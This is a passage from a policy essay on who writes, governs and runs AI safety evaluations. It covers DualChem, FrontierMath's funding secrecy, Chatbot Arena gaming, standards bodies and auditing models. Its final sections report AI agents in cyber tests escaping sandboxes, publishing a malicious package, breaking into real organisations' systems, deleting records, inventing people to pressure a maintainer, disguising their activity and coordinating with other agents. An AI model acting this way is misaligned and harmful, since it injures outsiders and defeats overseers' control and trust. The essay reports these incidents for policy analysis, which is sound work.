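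### What the author decides

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, shows how a company and government can share the work of writing an evaluation. It is the first product of Scale's February 2025 agreement with CAISSI. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISSI and other government experts helped to set the scope and the categories of question. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions on tasks such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Either an honest researcher or somebody planning harm might ask these questions.

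*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help. Models often identified a question as potentially harmful but answered it anyway.

The gain of 16 points is large, but its meaning depends on the study's design. Scale wanted to measure how much a model helps a novice, but a chemistry graduate is not really a novice. The assisted score is also close to an average model's score alone, so the participants may mostly have passed on the model's answers. Answering questions is also easier than making something in a laboratory. The collaboration took about 20 months, during which developers replaced their leading models several times. Scale also has interests of its own.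 It would like to build more such tests for the government, and Meta, which develops models itself, bought a large minority stake in it in 2025.

About a month later OpenAI released a chemistry test that it had written itself. Its announcement, *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, describes 99 problems in drug design, based on 117 papers and patents. The company's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5% of the available credit. DualChem suggests that models readily answer questions that could help a poisoner, and OpenAI's test suggests that they may soon help to develop medicines. Both may well be true, but someone who read about only one test would miss the other finding. OpenAI acknowledged its test's limits. It ran the problems only on its own models and, as Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports, could not rule out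 that those models had already been exposed to the published sources.

Even honest authors can choose convenient questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that evaluators' choices depend heavily on existing practice, which may not produce the information decision-makers need. A company that hopes to sell to drug firms will think of testing drug design, while an agency that worries about terrorism will think of testing knowledge of poisons and may pay too little attention to the benefits of the same knowledge.

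Scoring gives the author almost as much influence over the result. OpenAI's test has four parts: reconstructing molecules, explaining evidence, choosing compounds and predicting their properties. GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older model, earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstruction but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting properties. Its overall score was 83.3%. If the four parts counted equally, even a perfect mark for explanation would have brought its total to only about 74%. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its weighting, but a drug company that mainly wants help choosing compounds should care more about the low marks than the total. In a safety test, an author who counts refusals as wrong answers will make a cautious model appear to know less than it does.

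The author also decides how hard to try to draw out what a model can do, which testers call elicitation. This includes how long the model may think, which tools it gets and how many attempts it has. OpenAI's chemistry test allowed one attempt at each question, without tools or feedback. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, lets a model write and run computer programs before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Epoch tested the released o3 the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released model for speed. Both scores could have been reported honestly, since the model and the conditions differed.

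A developer advertising a model's mathematical ability wants the highest score it can get. When it tests whether the same model can help with weapons, its incentive reverses, because a low score makes release easier. A written standard should therefore set the minimum effort testers must make to elicit dangerous capabilities, and preferably someone who doesn't want to sell the model should write it. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from a network of government testing institutes, makes a start by including elicitation experiments among the steps that outside evaluators should follow.

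### Keeping the questions secret

If a model's training data contain the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Developers can also train on similar questions until the model does well on the test but improves little at anything else. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, and Scale withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Keeping the questions secret helps only if developers don't have them either, and one developer had the questions for FrontierMath.

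Epoch AI wanted a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. It approached several potential funders and chose OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 then in preparation, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Epoch didn't tell the public who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

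More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch had been free to tell them that much, and later admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

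That test was to use the 50 extra problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called for problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, because he thought this arrangement was inadequate. He was right that it left a gap, since a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had only a private promise to rely on. Epoch, a research group with no model to sell, had also given OpenAI control over what Epoch could say about its own test.

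Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It now discloses on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Testers have also kept questions from the company they are testing. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch itself entered the hardest FrontierMath problems into a new system, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

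A more radical solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, so there is no answer key to leak. In September 2026 Epoch added a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. This approach works well in mathematics but would be reckless in tests about weapons, because a model that passed would have invented something dangerous, and checking the answer might require building it.

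Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public. Outside mathematicians would probably have caught some of the errors earlier if they had been able to read the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, so anyone who used the benchmark to compare models was not badly misled. In a safety test with a fixed threshold, however, errors that lower scores could make a dangerous model look safe.

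One way to limit both problems is to have different people write the questions and run the test, and to let an official body hold the questions. NIST started such a programme in summer 2026. Outside researchers supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST provides common scoring, according to Defense One (2026). The first tasks concern image analysis, so the programme hasn't yet shown that the method works for dangerous abilities. Whoever holds the questions will also need a steady supply of new ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about newer models' abilities.

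### When the public writes the questions

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, seems to avoid the problem of who should write the test. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the gap between their scores. Users add new questions every day, so no developer can memorise the test.

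Developers could still gain an advantage through the site's rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

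A model's score depends partly on its real appeal to voters and partly on luck in the questions and voters it gets. A company that submits many versions and keeps the highest score will tend to pick one that was lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about plus or minus 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high. This advantage should shrink as the released model collects new votes, but real differences between versions would remain. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

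The researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they couldn't measure how much it gained. Their simulations don't settle the matter, because they put the benefit at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and the Arena's organisers disputed the analysis. The experiment with identical copies is still hard to dismiss, since any gap between their scores must be due to chance.

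Access to the public's questions was uneven as well. By the researchers' estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with published weights shared about 30%. Developers can train on past questions to improve a model's results on new ones, because the two are similar enough. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

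Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Similar rules would make sense for safety tests, where a developer could write five versions of an evaluation, run them all and report only the most reassuring result. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring developers to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance. A regulator could then ask about the four that went unreported, much as the FDA can hold a drug company to the protocol it agreed to before the trial.

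## Who should set the standards, and who decides what is safe enough?

A regulator with a full register of a developer's safety tests would know which tests the developer ran and how the model scored, but would need an existing standard for acceptable results to judge whether a score was good enough. Other standards cover how to measure something, how developers must behave (a duty to run the chemistry study before release, for example) and how testers must behave (a ban on graders who own shares in the company).

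### Four kinds of standard

Government institutes have done much of the public work on how to evaluate AI models. In July 2026 their international network issued the NAAIMES guide, its first for outside testers. According to UK AISI, it explains how to make evaluations comparable, how to keep refining elicitation and which logs to keep. It covers only automated tests that someone else has already written, such as sets of multiple-choice questions, and not studies with human novices. The institutes had earlier agreed, also according to UK AISI, that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they build or run anything. The need to state something so basic shows that the field is young. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

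In the United States, NIST is drafting a testing standard for private bodies to finish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, wants the draft to treat advanced general-purpose models separately. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) points NIST to four of the Forum's reports, including one on thresholds, as a record of current practice. This is an efficient way to pass on experience that few people outside the companies have, but it could also turn the companies' current practices into the national standard. NIST's own AI testing centre would be the obvious body to write an alternative, but by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*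 (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers measure or what they accept.

Hardly anyone outside the companies has written a standard for acceptable test results. Developers set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves the thresholds to them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most large developers signed in 2025, also lets developers choose how much risk to accept, but they must justify their choice. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law, according to CalMatters.

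Rules on how developers must behave are further along. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers matters such as who in a company is responsible for risk and how the company reviews its own work, but doesn't limit what a model may do. The European Code goes further for frontier models, though its interpretation is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, examines how to interpret a single commitment, on who inside a company must own, oversee, monitor and check its risks. Other rules, such as containment standards, don't exist yet. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards, after models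 had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems.

Standards for testers are mostly recent. In 2025 ISO and IEC published requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU AI Office held on what makes an outsider competent and independent enough to test a model. For frontier models, testers themselves have written some of the most detailed rules.

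### The evaluators' letter

The heads of several frontier companies had already called for embedded assessors, outside testers who work inside a developer for a period, when the testers published their terms in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, organised the statement. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. More than 200 researchers and evaluators eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several testing organisations.

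AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) makes five demands of the companies:

- They should use assessors who control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company should own or govern an assessor, be a major customer for its other services, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- They should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
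- They should let assessors publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only temporary redactions for a few listed reasons, and speak directly to the company's board.
- They should not retaliate against unwelcome findings, for example by suing, and assessors should have funding that survives such findings.
- They should give assessors the access that their own highly privileged employees have.

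The five demands don't specify what test result is acceptable, so a company could meet all of them, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The signatories describe the list as incomplete and want someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

They cite the example of AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the Forum published in December 2025. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One question in AEF-1 is whether anyone on the evaluation works "simultaneously" for the developer or a direct competitor. A tester who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors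 about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The Forum could easily copy that rule, which would require more disclosure without barring anyone. It hadn't done so, which is a small example of what can go wrong when people write the rules for their own profession. Its members may not have noticed the gap, because moving between developers and testers is so common in their field.

### From proposal to ballot

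ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee whose members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. A new standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual voting or comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the members voting must agree to start, and at least four or five countries must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | None |
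| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the group revises the text | 8 weeks or more |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment; two-thirds of the committee's participating members must approve, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | National bodies vote yes or no; the committee can skip this if the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |

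If the committee skips none of these periods, they alone add up to at least 40 weeks. Drafting and answering comments take longer, and ISO puts the usual time from first proposal to publication at about three years. "Consensus" here means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, not that everyone agrees. The committee therefore has to work through objections even when it has the votes to ignore them, which lets a determined minority delay a text.

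CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a similar process, but their standards can carry legal weight. If the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked the two bodies for standards under the AI Act in May 2023, as the European Ombudsman recounts, and wanted them by April 2025. The first citation came on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

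Three years and five months is quick for a European standard. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) puts the average at about six years, which the Commission now hopes to cut to four. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 only two months before the Commission made its request, and replaced it several times before the first citation, so a test written for GPT-4 would have been out of date before anyone could cite it.

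The committee avoided that problem partly by writing about something that changes slowly. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the cited standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, so the standard isn't aimed at frontier models. It covers how a company organises its compliance and sets few requirements for how well a particular product must perform. PIP also had a certified quality system, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee, JTC 21, acknowledged in comments reported by Euronews (2025) that a product can earn its CE mark through the right processes and still discriminate.

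The delay also changed the law. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that EU legislators have moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the standards were late. Private committees therefore helped to postpone a law, although nobody had voted to give them that power. The new dates are fixed, so another late standard won't automatically cause another postponement.

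In October 2026 the Commission proposed letting companies rely on some intermediate results before a standard is complete, and using more specifications from outside the official bodies. This should help, but a body that consults more than two dozen countries will still be too slow to keep up with a developer that updates its model every few weeks. Consensus bodies seem better suited to rules that can last for years, such as those on vocabulary, record-keeping and testers' conflicts of interest. Whoever writes the test questions and score thresholds needs to be able to revise them within weeks.

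### Who sits on the committees

In principle anyone with relevant expertise can help write a standard, usually through a national body, but standards bodies don't usually pay the experts, so somebody else has to. An expert who gives one day a week to a standard that takes three years will spend roughly 150 working days on it, plus travel. A large developer would hardly notice the cost, but a consumer group with five employees would be giving a noticeable share of its staff time to one document. The EU subsidises a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standards work, but they can comment, not vote.

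The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted the people working on AI in three national standards bodies. Euronews reports that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Companies employ many of the people who understand the subject, so a corporate majority doesn't prove that a standard is weak. The majority matters more when a committee has to choose between a requirement that is cheap to meet and a stricter one.

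Outsiders have trouble finding out how the committee made such choices. The trade unions' bulletin on the work, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. According to the European Ombudsman, when Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the lack of public minutes, the European Commission answered that data protection and copyright prevented their release. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) maintained that transparency was a key principle of the standards bodies and that all participants had to respect a code of conduct.

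The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission was holding the bodies to account and reviewing the substance of their standards before approving them. But she still asked it for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The copyright argument in particular seems weak. The EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards of this type, and there seems to be little reason to keep the reasoning behind a standard much more secret than the standard itself.

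### A large committee or a small commission

Business groups generally prefer these established bodies to new public ones. They argued this in California in 2026, when a bill called SB 813 proposed a seven-person state commission to write standards for AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from before the bill became law, summarises the California Chamber of Commerce's argument that no seven people could understand all the settings where AI is used, including hospitals, banks, power grids and laboratories. The Chamber said established bodies can convene thousands of experts in specialised committees "over many years". It also complained that the bill didn't specify whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding in practice, or whether the public could comment on them and challenge them in court.

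The seven members would not have had to write everything themselves, which weakens the argument about expertise. The bill told them to review existing standards, convene working groups and consult outside experts, and the legislature's analysts suggested adding staff. The members could have relied on that help to make decisions, as a judge who isn't an engineer does in a case about a bridge. Businesses that build or use AI would have held two of the seven seats (29%), about half the share that business has in the three national bodies. The other five seats would have gone to an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

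The Chamber's point about procedure is stronger. A standard can become compulsory in practice if courts, insurers or customers start to rely on it, and the public should be able to comment before that happens. But this objection applies at least as strongly to private committees that keep their minutes confidential.

The Chamber and other trade associations had also opposed an earlier bill on AI auditors, partly because the field lacked comprehensive standards. If legislators must wait for standards before they require audits, and must leave those standards to bodies that take years to write them, companies will face no required audits in the meantime. The Chamber may sincerely want better standards, but its approach would benefit any member that wants to avoid audits.

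### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues reject both industry-led standards and fixed government rules. They argue that companies lack credibility when they write the standards for their own audits, that weak standards do harm by falsely reassuring the public, and that regulation tends to become static. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods as the technology changes, with continuing input from developers, auditors, governments and the public. The board would consider how companies train models and whether staff feel able to raise concerns, as well as the finished models. It would give auditors the authority to adapt their procedures rather than prescribe a single one.

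People who want an independent body to set the standards mainly point to nuclear power, aviation, accounting and medicines, which each have one that maintains public standards. Accounting is the closest match. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its standards. The board started quickly by adopting the accountants' existing standards as a stopgap in 2003, and some of them were still in force two decades later.

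A permanent board can take standard-setting away from the industry, but it won't necessarily be fast. An AI board would need deadlines for revising its rules, or rules that expire. It would also need legal power. The accounting board can discipline auditors because Congress gave it that authority. Without similar authority, an AI board could only publish advice that companies could ignore, as they can ignore AEF-1. It would also have to recruit from the small pool of people who now move between developers and testers. Manheim and colleagues are right that industry-led standards have a credibility problem, but a board would have the same problem if half its members hoped to work for a developer next.

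### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that the government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators could choose their own methods and would compete for clients on cost and quality. A regulator that let its clients miss the government's target would lose its licence.

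California's law uses part of this idea. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that backed SB 813, described it as a "market-based" approach in which the state sets the outcomes and accredited experts verify that they are met.

If government set the safety targets and left the choice of tests to private regulators, officials wouldn't have to keep up with every new testing method. This might work well for self-driving cars. A government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles, let one private regulator rely on simulations and another on road tests, and count the deaths, which would soon reveal a lax regulator.

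A government would have the same problem as insurers with rare disasters, because it would have no losses to count. A private regulator so lax that the models it approves carry a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Until a catastrophe happened, its record would look the same as a strict competitor's, and it would probably be cheaper and more popular with developers. To tell the two apart, the government would have to examine their methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped to do without. Regulatory markets look more promising for common failures, such as leaks of personal information, than for the risks that dominate the debate over frontier models.

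### How much risk is acceptable

Under all these proposals, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the testers all agreed that releasing a model would raise the chance of a mass poisoning next year by one in 10,000 and bring forward several new antibiotics. A chemist can help estimate both effects but has no special authority to say whether the benefit justifies the risk. Two people could accept both estimates and still disagree, because one worries more about disasters or thinks it matters that the victims never agreed to the risk.

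Britain's nuclear safety regulator has answered this question publicly. After a long public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sizewell B, the inspector recommended that the regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988, setting the upper limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Radiation is equally harmful to both groups, but the public's limit is ten times stricter because workers chose the job and are paid for it. That is a judgement about fairness, which no measurement could have produced. With AI, nearly everyone is in the same position as the public, exposed to a risk they did not choose and are not paid to take.

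Developers can reply that for now only they can set thresholds that work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, makes a version of this argument. It says that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) likewise has companies' internal teams assess capabilities and safeguards, with outsiders supplementing them where appropriate. A legislature that banned any model that raises novices' test scores by ten points would be guessing, since nobody knows how many extra attacks a ten-point gain would lead to. The threshold would also become meaningless once developers changed the test.

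This is a good argument about scores, but it doesn't apply to how much harm the public should tolerate. Developers also have a reason to set lenient standards for themselves, particularly when they are competing. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible business decision, but a competitor's carelessness would not make OpenAI's model any less dangerous to the public.

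Setting the standards and deciding what is safe enough can be jobs for different people. In aviation, the FAA sets the safety requirement and Boeing proposes how to show that its aircraft meet it. For AI, a legislature or a body answerable to it could state the harm it won't accept, and each developer could propose a test score that corresponds to that limit and defend its reasoning to outside experts. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe as precisely as the risk from a reactor, so the first public limits would probably have to be comparisons, such as a rule that a model may give novices no significant help beyond what they could get without it. Somebody would still have to keep the baseline fixed. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, ten releases that each add three points to novices' scores would raise them by 30 points, though no single release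 would look alarming.

At least one developer has moved towards supporting binding public limits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic arguing in 2024 that it wasn't yet obvious what standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype regime. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fall short of "high standards of safety". Someone would still have to decide how high those standards should be. According to CalMatters, about three in four Californians want the government to require testing of advanced models, but few people anywhere have had a chance to say what result they would accept. Most of the people a dangerous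 model could harm live outside the United States and can't vote for the legislators who might decide.

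## Who should run the tests?

Once a legislature has set a limit on the harm it will accept, someone has to test whether a particular model stays within it. That could be the developer, a government institute, a private firm, or researchers independent of all three. To decide who should do it, Stein and colleagues studied how other industries assign the job.

### Nine auditing systems

The study compares eight American systems and one European one. The researchers rated seven conditions in each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Four of the conditions make up what they call criticality: how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditor's information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills and the amount of public attention. The last column of the table scales each regulator's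 auditing staff to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, the study's figure for American generative AI in 2024.

| System | Average rating | Regulator's auditing staff | Staff scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 | about 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | about 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | about 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | no estimate | no estimate |
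| Cybersecurity at defence contractors | 1.86 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | 30 | under 30 |
| Accounts of public companies | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |

The study finds that public bodies are heavily involved in developing aircraft audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

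Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a rule with three steps. The first is to decide whether a test is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should run the test, because independence matters more than cost. A company should pick its own auditor only when the risk is well understood and the procedure is standard. The second step is to see who has the staff, skills and access, or could soon build them. Private firms can do the work if there are many audits and little of the information is secret. The third step is to choose the kind of auditor that has the qualities the job needs.

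For AI, the researchers recommend that governments take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and expose sensitive information. Private testers under public supervision would run standard black-box benchmarks and check a developer's governance and most of its security. For example, a chemical-weapons test that uses secret knowledge and a model stripped of its refusals would go to the government, while a private firm could run a published set of multiple-choice chemistry questions.

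The study doesn't measure whether any of the nine systems works. It assumes that a system works well when the auditor's qualities suit the conditions, so it can describe what governments usually do but can't show that they are right to do it. It treats aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, but even there a regulator with full formal powers can see little of the evidence. Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

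Stein and colleagues conclude that testing advanced AI in a country like the United States could take hundreds of public staff. The scaled figures in the table are weak support for this, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The nuclear figure comes from dividing 36 officials by a market of only about half a billion dollars. The accounting figure counts two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which had roughly 900 employees. The method also ties staff to revenue, so the estimate would quadruple if developers' revenue did, even if the number of models stayed the same.

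Their second estimate, which counts the people needed to test one model, is more useful. If the risks prove high, they expect four jobs to each take 10 to 100 people a month: attacks on the model by experts, tests that give it extensive tools, studies of how people use it, and assessments of its wider effects on society. Standard benchmarks need one to three people for a week. Together, the four large jobs take 40 to 400 person-months, so an institute with 300 testers could test 9 to 90 major models a year.

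### The three steps since 2024

It is easier now than in 2024 to judge how critical the tests are. That year, Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI an average rating of anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is just above their rating for credit ratings, and the high end is above their rating for nuclear cybersecurity. They rated the sensitivity of the information as low because few secrecy rules applied to it, though they said it could be high for some audits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Stein and colleagues measure sensitivity by the strictest secrecy rule in force, so tests of this kind would now get their highest sensitivity rating. Models have also broken into real companies' systems. For cyberattacks, at least, the first step now clearly leads to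 a public tester.

The American government can get access to the leading models but has little money to test them. The market is still concentrated enough for a government to test every important American model, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five of the largest American developers had agreed to let CAISI try their models before release. But the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $200,000, including computing, that would pay for 50 people.

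The third step depends on the qualities the study ascribes to each kind of tester. One is that public bodies will be independent, which is doubtful in the United States. The study also leaves out whether a tester can stop a dangerous test from hurting bystanders, which turned out to matter a great deal in 2026.

### Tests that attacked real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

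All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties'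 systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

As the developer, Anthropic could then investigate the incidents in ways that outsiders can't. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It also examined the models' internal activity and restarted them from chosen points in the incidents with altered evidence, to see whether they would still attack. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

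The same investigation shows why a developer shouldn't be the only tester. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first scan missed it, and the company found the relevant transcripts only while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. Preparing for an outside review thus improved the evidence before METR had reached any conclusions. METR's agreement initially ran for eight weeks and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it.

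Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After more work it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their targets were real, and that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Anthropic attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which is believable, and corrected it publicly. But the first explanation was better for a company that sells the models, and until METR reported, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic to revise it. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

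UK AISI, a government tester, had the same problem at almost the same time. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted hacking challenges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. Another left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

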